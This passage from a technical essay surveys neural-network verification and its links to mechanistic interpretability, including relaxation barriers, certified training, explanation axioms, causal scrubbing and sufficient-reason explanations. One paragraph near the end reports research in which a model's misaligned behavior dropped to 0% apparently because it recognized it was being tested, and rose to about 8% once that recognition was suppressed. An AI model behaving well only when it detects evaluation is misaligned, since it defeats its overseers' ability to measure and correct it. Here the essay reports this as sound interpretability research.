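Companies that sell or use analyzers for all kinds of code cannot spend years on each family of programs. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes how academics turned a research tool into a commercial product, Coverity. The tool is designed to find as many errors as possible, not to prove that none remain. It can ignore constructs that cause many false alarms and even skip whole files.

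Speed alone does not explain this choice. Customers mostly ran Coverity overnight, which required it to analyze at least 1,400 lines a minute. Astrée had managed about 1,300 a minute on its 2003 test program, with older hardware. But Coverity's engineers also had to show potential customers good results within hours, on millions of lines of unfamiliar code. Users usually dismissed a warning as false if they did not understand it. By the end of 2009, Coverity had about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code in total.

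Facebook made a similar choice for tools such as Infer, which analyze codebases of up to 100 million lines. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) recommends balancing missed bugs against reports that nobody acts on. This standard differs from mathematical precision because people can ignore a report even when it is correct.

*In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits et al., 2015) argues that such compromises are nearly universal. Its authors knew of no realistic tool for analyzing whole programs that was free of deliberate unsoundness. Most tools cover all the behaviors of common language features but ignore some behaviors of difficult ones, such as JavaScript's eval, which runs a piece of text as code. Covering everything that eval might do would make the results too imprecise to be useful. The manifesto calls these analyses "soundy". (Astrée avoids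 the problem by accepting only a restricted form of C.)

The manifesto criticizes papers for often mentioning exceptions such as eval only in passing, although nearly every large JavaScript program uses it. It recommends that researchers state each exception and measure how much it matters. The same advice would suit a partial bound on a neural network, such as one that treats attention weights as fixed when they depend on the input.

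Peter O'Hearn, one of the authors of the Facebook article, also gave bug-finding a theory of its own, incorrectness logic. Let P be a set of starting states and F(P) the set of states that the program can reach from them. A proof of correctness and a proof of incorrectness use opposite inclusions:

correctness: F(P) ⊆ Q

incorrectness: Q ⊆ F(P)

For the program that returns x·x with x in [−1, 1], the set [−1, 1] satisfies the first line and [0.25, 1] satisfies the second. In an incorrectness proof, each state in Q is reachable by some real run, so any error state in Q is a real bug. The analysis may drop cases that take too much computation, but then it can miss bugs. Network verifiers use the first kind of reasoning for bounds and the second for counterexamples.

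### Why exact verification is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, where verifying means deciding whether some input that meets given linear constraints leads to an output that meets others. If the answer is "yes", it is easy to check by running the network on that input. But no known algorithm answers all such questions in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

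The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, for example "x or not y or z". In a simplified version of the proof, each variable is an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The neuron ReLU(y − x − z) outputs 1 if the choices break this clause and 0 if they satisfy it. To penalize values between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The sum of all these terms is never negative, and some input makes it 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

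A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output stays positive could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. The theorem concerns the worst case and says nothing about how hard a typical trained network is. (Finding a smallest circuit that explains a behavior is also computationally hard in the worst case.)

### The convex barrier

A verifier can avoid exponential cost by using linear bounds without splitting into cases, but then it cannot always be exact. The tightest convex shape around the graph of one ReLU is a triangle, bounded by the lines y = 0, y = z and the upper line that DeepZ and DeepPoly also use. Hadi Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that this triangle limits the precision of every method that relaxes one neuron at a time, and called the limit a convex relaxation barrier.

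Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, illustrate it with the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 on the network's output. This bound can reach 1.5, although the output never exceeds 1. Baader and others proved in 2024 that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂).

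A multi-neuron relaxation constrains several neurons of a layer together. In the example, it can include the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which holds because neither input exceeds 1. Adding x₂ to both sides gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

Mao and colleagues then proved that relaxing neurons together, even a whole layer at once, does not always give exact bounds. In their example, a hidden layer with two neurons can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex shape that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the hidden values u₁ and u₂. The result is at least 1 for every input to the network, but the formula gives 0 at (1, 1), so no relaxation that works one layer at a time can prove a lower bound above 0.

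Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers together does not remove the limit unless the relaxation covers the entire network at once. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, the same construction works with extra layers that merely copy their inputs. The result also extends to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, and the proofs are formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

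The theorem shows that, for a relaxation fixed in advance, there is a network it cannot bound tightly. This does not rule out tight bounds for a particular trained network. The theorem also does not apply to branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. Mao and colleagues proved that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation, and found an example where it needs exponentially fewer. Their count assumes that the verifier continues until its bounds are exact. Practical verifiers stop once they have proved the property, and a stronger relaxation takes longer on each case, so the saving in practice may be smaller.

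Another way around the barrier is to change the network without changing what it computes. For any ReLU network and input region, Mao and colleagues construct an equivalent network that their strongest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. This shows that such a network exists but does not help anyone find it, because the construction clips the output to its true range, which the designer must already know.

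### The limits of intervals

Theorems about interval bounds depend heavily on whether the network is chosen before or after the function. Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds that are correct to within that tolerance. In this theorem, the designer chooses the network after seeing the function.

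The same three researchers later proved an impossibility result for the opposite order. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness specification for those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, spaced 2 apart, for which interval analysis cannot prove that any such network classifies them robustly at that radius. The regions around the points do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but interval analysis cannot certify one with a single hidden layer.

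### Training networks that are easier to bound

Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how easy they are to bound. For x in [0, 1], both ReLU(x) and ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) equal x. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 1] for the first but [−2, 3] for the second, because it bounds the two terms separately even though they increase together.

Certified training steers a network towards weights that make its outputs easy to bound. In addition to reducing the error on each training example, as ordinary training does, it has a verifier bound the outputs over a small region around the example and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. When the verifier uses intervals, every step of the calculation is simple arithmetic, so the training algorithm can work out how each weight affects the bounds. Many methods start with tiny regions and enlarge them gradually,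 because the bounds on an untrained network would otherwise be too loose to guide training.

Training networks to be easier to verify lowers their accuracy, partly because they lose some freedom to combine large terms that cancel. Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published typical figures in 2024 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When each color value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, their network classified about 80% of unaltered test images correctly, and a verifier could certify about 63% of all test images. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures were about 53% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the unaltered images correctly but come with no such guarantee.

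Tighter bounds do not always make training more effective. Training with plain intervals has often worked better than training with tighter relaxations, apparently because the tighter bounds change less smoothly with the weights, which makes them harder to optimize. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations might work better, but leave practical algorithms to future work.

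A further drawback for interpretability is that certified training produces a different network, so a tight bound on the retrained network proves nothing about the original. Researchers who want to explain an existing model can instead retrain only the replacement network, such as a sparse autoencoder.

### What carries over to networks

Networks are in some respects easier to analyze than programs. A single pass through a network has a fixed number of steps, so the verifier needs no widening. Gu and colleagues add that network verification uses bounded shapes, whereas program analysis often involves unbounded ones. Generating text with a language model introduces a loop, because each word becomes part of the next input. A claim about texts of unlimited length would need something like the stable interval in the widening example.

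The main methods from program analysis also carry over to neural networks, including tracing a failed proof back to the step that lost precision. But Astrée was so precise because its design drew on knowledge about the programs it analyzed. Its designers recognized the digital filters because control engineers use them often, and the analyzer could use the layout of the code as a rough guide to which variables belonged together. Most statements changed only a few variables, so it could also reuse most of its earlier results.

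Trained weights contain no such obvious clues. In a standard layer, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, and nobody wrote down what any group of neurons is for. The designers of Astrée could also assume that an alarm was false, because their test program had run for ten years without an error. Someone who fails to prove a property of a network usually has no comparable evidence that the property holds.

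Networks share basic operations, so a good transfer function for softmax is useful for many models. Gu and colleagues showed that language models can now write some of these functions, which may automate part of the work that took Astrée's designers years. But a general transfer function for softmax doesn't describe what a particular attention head has learned.

Mechanistic interpretability might supply that knowledge. If researchers found that a head's scores depend mainly on a few directions in its input, a verifier could track the relations among those directions precisely and use intervals for the rest, much as Astrée used small octagons. Jason Gross and colleagues tried a version of this idea on tiny transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and found that shorter proofs required a better understanding of the network.

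## Turning an explanation into a claim about every input

An explanation such as "this attention head copies the previous word" is too vague for a verifier to test. Someone first has to restate it as an inequality about a definite set of cases. Take again the toy network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x − 3), with a circuit that keeps only the first term. A provable claim about it has five parts:

| What to fix | In the toy example |
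|---|---|
| Claim region | Every x from −5 to 5 |
| Object explained | The whole network (it could also be one layer, or a circuit in a larger model) |
| Output measured | The network's single output |
| Tolerance δ | 2 |
| Treatment of the unexplained parts | Second term set to 0 |

Each of these choices affects how useful the proof is, and a smaller worst-case error does not always mean a better explanation. If the circuit sets the second term to 1 instead of 0, the tolerance on this region falls from 2 to 1, because the term always lies between 0 and 2 there. But the circuit is then wrong by 1 for every x from −3 upwards, where it used to be exact.

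For a claim about a single layer, the region is a set of activations. If the region is too small, some inputs may produce activations outside it, and the proof does not cover those inputs. A safe choice is an over-approximation of everything the earlier layers can produce.

The choice of output also matters. Classifiers and language models compute a score called a logit for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest logit. Adding 5 to every logit changes no decision, but an explanation that had matched the model's logits exactly would then be off by 5 on each one.

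The explanation also has to be specific enough to run. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2025) sketched a test of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 but did not fully carry it out. The original description of the circuit did not specify how the model combines several heads that do the same job, or whether the signal that suppresses a repeated name encodes the name itself or its position.

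### The difference network and the margin

To bound the gap between a model f and an explanation g, a researcher can join them into a difference network:

D(x) = f(x) − g(x)

The first layer of D stacks the first layers of f and g, so that both receive the same x. The middle layers run side by side with no connections between them, and a final affine step subtracts g's logits from f's. If g has fewer layers, extra ones can carry its values forward unchanged, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). The verifier then tries to prove, for every answer j and every x in the claim region, that

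−δ ≤ Dⱼ(x) ≤ δ

Suppose it succeeds, and that on some input the explanation picks answer i with margin m. The model's logit for i is at most δ below the explanation's, and its logit for any other answer j is at most δ above. Therefore

fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) ≥ (gᵢ(x) − δ) − (gⱼ(x) + δ) ≥ m − 2δ

If m > 2δ, the model picks the same answer as the explanation.

For example, suppose the explanation's two highest logits are 5.0 and 2.0, so m = 3.0. With δ = 1.2, the model's margin is at least 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6, which proves that the model and the explanation agree. With δ = 1.6, the bound is 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2, which doesn't show whether they agree. The model's logits might be 3.4 and 3.6, in which case it picks the other answer, or 6.6 and 3.6, in which case the margin is still 3.0.

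In that last case, both logits are off by the same amount in the same direction. A verifier can use this by bounding the error in fᵢ − fⱼ directly. If that error is at most η, the decision carries over wherever m > η. The smallest valid η is at most 2δ and can be much smaller, but the verifier has to bound pairs of logits instead of single ones.

The explanation's margin m usually varies over the region, so the proof may cover only the part where m is large enough. The difference network is also larger than the model, so this is a roundabout way to prove a single fact. The extra work makes more sense if one proven δ supports many later claims that the verifier can check on the small explanation alone. It may also be worthwhile if f and g share so much computation that most of the difference cancels.

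### Four axioms for an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues took their standard for explanations from abstract interpretation. They treat a network as a chain of steps t₁, …, tₙ that work on vectors, and an explanation as an equally long chain of readable steps h₁, …, hₙ that work on symbols, such as a list of clauses. After each step, an abstraction map αᵢ turns the network's vector into a symbol, and a concretization map γᵢ turns a symbol back into a vector. The analyst has to supply these maps for each explanation.

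Let vᵢ be the network's vector after i steps on input x, and sᵢ the explanation's symbol after i steps, starting from s₀ = α₀(x). Let y be the network's final answer and Rᵢ the part of the network that comes after step i. The explanation is ε-accurate if the following hold at every step, for inputs x drawn from a given distribution:

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | Pr[αᵢ(vᵢ) = sᵢ] ≥ 1 − ε |
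| 2. Component equivalence | Pr[αᵢ(vᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(vᵢ₋₁))] ≥ 1 − ε |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Pr[Rᵢ(γᵢ(sᵢ)) = y] ≥ 1 − ε |
| 4. Component replaceability | Pr[Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(vᵢ₋₁)))) = y] ≥ 1 − ε |

To check Axiom 1, the analyst runs the explanation from the beginning and compares its symbol with the network's state. For Axiom 2, the analyst restarts the explanation from the network's own state before each step, which tests that step by itself. Axioms 3 and 4 concern the final answer: the analyst puts the explanation's result back into the network and checks that the answer stays the same. (Two further axioms, which Palumbo and colleagues leave to future work, would require that a compiler can turn the explanation back into a network of the same architecture.)

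The analyst estimates ε from a sample. Each test input either violates a condition or doesn't, so the number of violations in N independent tests follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the observed number to calculate an upper limit on ε. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of ε at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many violations or fewer. With no violations, the limit solves (1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives about 3/N.

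### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer on 2-SAT, which has two terms in each clause and is much easier than 3-SAT. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model had to predict whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

The explanation has three steps. The model's first block parses the text into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 of the 512 hidden neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy (five variables have 32 possible assignments). The output layer then acts roughly as a logical OR, so one strongly active neuron is enough for the model to answer "satisfiable".

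They described the neurons in two ways. In the simpler version, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. In the other, a small decision tree predicts whether the neuron is active, and satisfying certain assignments can turn it off. The table gives the upper limits on ε for the decision trees, with the simpler version in brackets where it differs:

| Condition | After parsing | After the hidden neurons | Final answer |
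|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% (30.9%) | 1.3% (0.3%) |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% (30.9%) | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% (0.3%) | 1.3% (0.3%) |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% (0.3%) | 0.4% |

The 0.004% figure means that none of the 80,000 test formulas violated the condition. That figure depends on treating "a or b" and "b or a" as the same clause. If order counts, the error is 84.9%.

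The simpler version looks better if we check only the final answer, but it is much worse at predicting which neurons are active. An explanation can therefore match a model's answers while getting its intermediate steps wrong, so it makes sense to check both.

One part of the analysis did cover every possible formula. In the first block, the score between two tokens depends only on those tokens and their positions, so Palumbo and colleagues could compute the smallest and largest possible value of each score and combine these bounds in the softmax, much as in interval arithmetic. They found that, whatever the formula, the second term of every clause after the first keeps most of its attention within the clause. The final token spreads its attention almost evenly, with each token receiving between 0.0209 and 0.0285, compared with 0.0244 under an equal split.

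### A transformer that adds numbers

The other case study tested an existing explanation. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-block transformer that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. According to their explanation, the model represents a and b as sines and cosines at five frequencies w, then uses trigonometric identities to compute cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). For each candidate answer c, it adds up the five values of cos(w(a + b − c)), and the total is largest when c is correct.

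Palumbo and colleagues found no violations, which gave an ε of 0.000335. But the intermediate values are real numbers that rarely match exactly, so they needed a rule for when two states count as equal. For the middle step, two states counted as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, in both the model and the explanation. When the researchers rounded to one decimal place instead, ε was 1, the worst possible score. They acknowledge that the looser rule limits what can be learned from the test about internal steps.

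A tolerance would avoid this problem, because a verifier can bound the difference between two numbers without requiring them to be equal. A statistical estimate is also unnecessary for this model, because it has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs and a computer can check the conditions on all of them.

### What a sound version would require

Palumbo and colleagues keep the pair of maps and the step-by-step checks from abstract interpretation, but not the guarantee. For a single step, their condition and a sound one compare as follows:

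theirs: αᵢ(tᵢ(v)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(v)) with probability at least 1 − ε, where v is the network's state on a random input

sound: tᵢ(γᵢ₋₁(z)) ⊆ γᵢ(hᵢ(z)) for every symbol z

The sound condition is the one Gu and colleagues give for a transfer function, with hᵢ in place of F#. It contains no probability, so it covers rare inputs as well as common ones. Its concretization map returns a set of vectors, while Palumbo and colleagues' map returns one representative vector.

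The 2-SAT results show how much can depend on that one vector. The abstraction map counts a neuron as active if its activation is above 0.5, but the concretization map sets every active neuron to 2. When Palumbo and colleagues used 0.5 in both maps, the share of changed answers rose from 1.3% to 24.9%, and from 0.3% to 13.5% for the simpler version.

A sound concretization of "active" must include every activation above 0.5. For many formulas, some of those activations lead to one answer and some to the other, so a definite answer from the explanation would be unsound. The analyst could have the explanation return "unknown" for these formulas, or replace "active" with a more precise description, such as an interval for each neuron.

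*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses simplified networks that return sets. An algorithm builds each one by merging neurons and adding an interval large enough to cover the resulting error, so the simplified network's set always contains the original network's output. An explanation that met the soundness condition above would also need symbols that people can read.

### Why component checks do not add up

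Sound steps can be chained without weakening the guarantee, although the sets may become too wide to be useful. With probabilistic checks, the guarantee gets weaker at every step.

To see why, suppose that the explanation's symbol is correct after step i − 1 and that step i passes its component check. Then

αᵢ(vᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(vᵢ₋₁)) = hᵢ(sᵢ₋₁) = sᵢ

so the symbol is also correct after step i. It can be wrong only if it was already wrong before or if step i fails its check. The probability that at least one of these happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so each step adds at most ε. After n steps:

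Pr[αₙ(vₙ) = sₙ] ≥ 1 − nε

With 50 components and an ε of 0.02, the right side is 1 − 50 × 0.02 = 0, so the bound is vacuous. The component checks alone cannot give a better bound, because each component might fail on a different 2% of inputs, leaving no input on which all 50 are right. If the failures were independent, the chance of no failure would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, but an analyst would need a reason to assume independence.

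Checking the whole chain directly takes far fewer tests than adding up component errors. Guaranteeing 99% accuracy by adding up the errors of 50 components requires each error to be at most 0.02%, which takes about 15,000 test inputs without a failure to show. A direct test of prefix equivalence needs only about 300. For the replaceability axioms, Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar sum only by assuming that every step of the network is invertible and that γᵢ exactly undoes αᵢ. A ReLU breaks the first assumption because it sends every negative number to zero.

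They also deliberately damaged their 2-SAT explanation by giving each parsed clause a 1% chance of being replaced with a random one, which corrupts at least one of the ten clauses in roughly 9.5% of formulas. The component checks on the later steps gave the same results as before, but when the explanation was run from the start, the error in its final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Adding up the component errors would have allowed 28%. The actual error was much lower because many earlier mistakes don't change the result of the final OR.

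Replacing one component at a time can also miss errors when two components carry the same information, because an analyst can replace either one with a wrong explanation and see no change in the answer. Palumbo and colleagues propose a preliminary axiom in which the analyst replaces any set of components together. They note that nobody can efficiently evaluate the axiom in its current form. Even 50 components have about 10¹⁵ subsets.

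### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Two earlier approaches test an explanation by intervening on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the network and the explanation as two causal models, and aligns each variable in the explanation with a group of neurons. In an interchange intervention, the researcher sets those neurons to the values they take on another input and makes the matching change in the explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network and the explanation give the same output.

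For a small enough problem, a researcher can try every intervention. In one example, a hand-built network receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Each intervention uses one input as the base and one as the source for each of the explanation's two intermediate variables, which gives 81³, or 531,441, combinations. For larger models, researchers generally sample interventions, so the accuracy is an average over the sample.

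Geiger and colleagues describe abstract interpretation as a special case of causal abstraction, in which each variable in the explanation matches a single variable in the network. But exact causal abstraction requires equality, while a sound transfer function only has to return a description that contains the true values. For instance, the interval rule for x·x is sound but not exact. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the strict requirement makes it hard to reason about partial or imperfect explanations. In 2019, Sander Beckers and others proposed an approximate version that uses the largest error over all interventions, which is closer to a sound bound than an average is.

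Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests hypotheses about a model by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component only checks whether the first number in the input is above 3. Its activation on an input that starts with 5 should then work just as well on one that starts with 8. The algorithm makes many such swaps together, chosen at random from those the hypothesis permits, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. For a simple hypothesis about how a two-layer model continues repeated sequences, 35% remained, rising to 86% after several refinements to the hypothesis.

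A wrong hypothesis can still get a good score. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. A hypothesis can also score too well if it omits a mechanism that hurts performance on the inputs tested. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most, which would bring the test closer to a worst-case test.

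Palumbo and colleagues point out that causal abstraction has a counterpart to α but not to γ, while causal scrubbing has a counterpart to γ but not to α. As usually applied, neither approach directly compares internal states. Both can give a perfect score to an explanation that says a component stores x when it stores 1/x. The four axioms can catch this mistake if α and γ must be linear, but not if they can be any functions.

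### Whether explanations need proofs

Advocates of proof compare interpretability to debugging. A programmer who finds a fault wants to locate its cause, fix it, and know that the fix broke nothing else. For a neural network, locating the cause of a behavior would include determining whether the behavior can occur without the suspected mechanism. A good fix would remove the fault throughout a stated domain and leave other behavior there unchanged. These are claims about every input in the domain, so testing a sample cannot establish them.

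Researchers might build up a collection of limited proofs, each about one mechanism on a bounded set of inputs. The advocates do not expect anyone to prove that a language model will never produce harmful output. Similarly, programmers can prove that particular routines use memory safely, although nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash. Standard attention is a major obstacle, and some advocates would redesign it to make verification easier.

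Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for judging interpretability by experiment. The company's interpretability team has turned away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which have measurable results that would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. In 2024, its researchers tried to reduce the autoencoders' error in reproducing a model's activations, but they could not say what a lower, nonzero error meant in practice. They learned more by testing predictions. For example, they expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false.

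The margin argument partly answers the question of what an error means, since a proven δ shows which of the explanation's decisions also hold for the model. But the argument is useful only if someone can prove a small enough δ.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also gives an example of success without a proof. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, apparently because the model recognized the tests. Researchers then subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They needed no proof because real examples are enough to show that bad behavior exists.

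Experiments can also show whether a tool helps anyone, which a proof of faithfulness cannot do. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how changes to a prompt would affect a language model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of causal scrubbing, later argued in a comment on Redwood Research's post that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy size. Shlegeris doubted that anyone would, and recommended judging methods by their performance on practical tasks instead. If explanations of whole models fail even when they only have to be accurate on average, explanations that must hold on every input will be harder to find. The objection is weaker against claims about a single mechanism on a narrow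 region of inputs.

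## Explanations that name sufficient inputs or activation patterns

The earliest explanations to come with proofs described single inputs rather than a network's internal steps. Each one listed features of an input, such as certain pixels of an image, whose values force the prediction whatever values the other features take. Researchers call such a list a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) found them by encoding a network as constraints and passing these to a solver. Other researchers then looked for sufficient conditions inside the network, stated as which neurons are on or off.

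### Freeing one feature at a time

Let f(x) be the class that the network predicts for an input x, and let Z be the claim region. A set S of features is a sufficient reason if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in Z that has the same values as x on S

The set of all input features is always sufficient, so researchers look for smaller sufficient sets. Such a set, called a sufficient reason, is minimal if removing any single feature makes it insufficient.

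A greedy algorithm finds a minimal sufficient set S. It starts with every feature in S and considers them one at a time. For each feature, a verifier checks whether the prediction could change if that feature varied along with those already removed. If the verifier proves that it could not, the algorithm removes the feature from S; otherwise, the feature stays. One pass is enough because removing more features only gives the prediction more ways to change, so a feature that had to stay earlier still has to stay at the end.

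Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5, where each input is 0 or 1, and all three inputs are 1. If the algorithm tries x₁ first, it can free x₁, because x₂ and x₃ still add up to 2. Freeing either x₂ or x₃ as well would let the sum fall to 1, so both stay fixed and the explanation is {x₂, x₃}. If the algorithm starts with x₂ and x₃, it can free both, because 2x₁ is already 2, and the explanation is {x₁}. Both explanations are minimal, although {x₁} is smaller. Finding the smallest explanation can be far harder than finding a minimal one.

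The order therefore affects which explanation the user gets. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, but the explanation was supposed to reveal that.

The result also depends on the verifier. *VeriX* (2022) shows that a sound verifier always yields a valid explanation, and that one which is also complete yields a minimal explanation. If the verifier is sound but incomplete, false alarms can add unnecessary features to the explanation. For example, suppose a network computes the x₂ term above as ReLU(3x₂) − ReLU(2x₂), which equals x₂ but, as before, has interval bounds of [−2, 3]. With x₂ free, the lower bound on the whole sum is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so the verifier cannot prove that x₂ is safe to free. The algorithm keeps x₂, then frees x₃ but not x₁, and returns {x₁, x₂}. This explanation is valid but larger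 than necessary, because x₁ alone is sufficient.

The algorithm needs one verifier query per feature, or 784 for a small image of a handwritten digit. Checking every feature separately and then freeing all those that pass would be unsound. In the example, each of the three inputs is safe to free by itself, but freeing all three lets the sum fall to 0.

Boumazouza and colleagues free many features at once by using the linear bounds that CROWN computes. These bounds limit how much freeing each feature can reduce the margin. In the example, the sum exceeds the threshold by 2.5, and freeing x₁, x₂ and x₃ can reduce this margin by at most 2, 1 and 1 respectively. Any group of features whose maximum reductions add up to less than 2.5 is safe to free together, and choosing the largest such group is a version of the knapsack problem. Here the largest group is x₂ and x₃. The method gave smaller explanations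 in less time than VeriX+, the improved version of VeriX in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024). It also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image classifier that exact methods could not handle. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also saves time, by reusing case splits from earlier queries when the verifier uses branch and bound.

### Explaining a smaller network first

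In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Shahaf Bassan and colleagues speed up each query by running it on a smaller network of the kind described earlier, which outputs sets. To build this network, they first bound every neuron's output over the inputs that the query allows. Then they find neurons that behave alike, such as sigmoid neurons whose outputs all stay close to 1. They delete these neurons and add an interval to each neuron in the next layer, wide enough to cover anything the deleted neurons could have contributed.

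For example, suppose a neuron's input is 2h₁ + 3h₂ + h₃ + 1, where h₁ lies in [0.97, 1] and h₂ in [0.98, 1]. The first two terms contribute between 4.88 and 5, so the smaller network replaces this input with h₃ + [5.88, 6]. The true value always lies inside this interval.

Because the smaller network's set contains the original network's output, a sufficient reason for the smaller network is also one for the original. Suppose that, for every allowed input, the lowest possible score for the predicted class t is at least as high as the highest possible score for any other class j. Then

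original score of t ≥ lowest score of t ≥ highest score of j ≥ original score of j

so the original network still prefers t, ties aside.

A failed check on the smaller network does not prove that the original would fail it too, so the algorithm takes an input on which the smaller network's answer could change and runs the original on it. If the original's answer changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, merging neurons may have caused the failure, so the algorithm restores some of them and repeats the check. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% at each step until it determines whether the feature is needed or has restored the original network.

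The researchers compared this with the ordinary greedy search on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. The table gives the average time to finish, and the average number of pixels left in the explanation if both methods had to stop at a time limit of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 seconds respectively:

| Images | Time, ordinary search | Time, smaller networks | Pixels left, ordinary search | Pixels left, smaller networks |
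|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (784 pixels) | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The difference in size comes entirely from speed, because both methods reach the same explanation given enough time. Gradual refinement also matters. On the digits, a network fixed at 10% of its neurons left 507 pixels in the explanation at the time limit because it was too imprecise, and one fixed at 90% left 373 because its queries took too long.

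Two popular sampling-based methods, Anchors and SIS, did badly on the same test. At most a quarter of their explanations for digits were actually sufficient, as were at most 3% of those for CIFAR-10. However, Anchors took only about a second per image.

However, the proofs cover only small changes to the "free" pixels, at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. If changing all the pixels by up to that amount cannot alter the prediction, the greedy algorithm removes every pixel and the explanation is empty. Such an explanation shows which pixels have to stay fixed for the prediction to withstand small changes. It does not show why the network classifies the image as a 7, since the explanation may be empty even when that classification is confident and robust.

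### Patterns of active neurons

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for sufficient conditions inside the network. Their patterns specify that certain ReLU neurons are on (positive) and others off (zero), and leave the rest open. A verifier then tries to prove that every input that produces the pattern also produces a given output. They illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two hidden layers:

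a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(0.1b − 0.5a)

The network predicts class 1 if c > d. If a is on and b is off, then c = 0.5a and d = 0, so the prediction must be class 1. This pattern holds in the quarter of the plane where x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

It misses some inputs of class 1. The inputs (1, 0), in class 1, and (4, 3), in class 2, both turn on a and b, so no first-layer pattern that is sufficient for class 1 can cover (1, 0). In the second layer, the pattern "c on, d off" covers every input of class 1, but it does little more than restate the decision. Gopinath and colleagues warn that patterns too close to the output are uninteresting.

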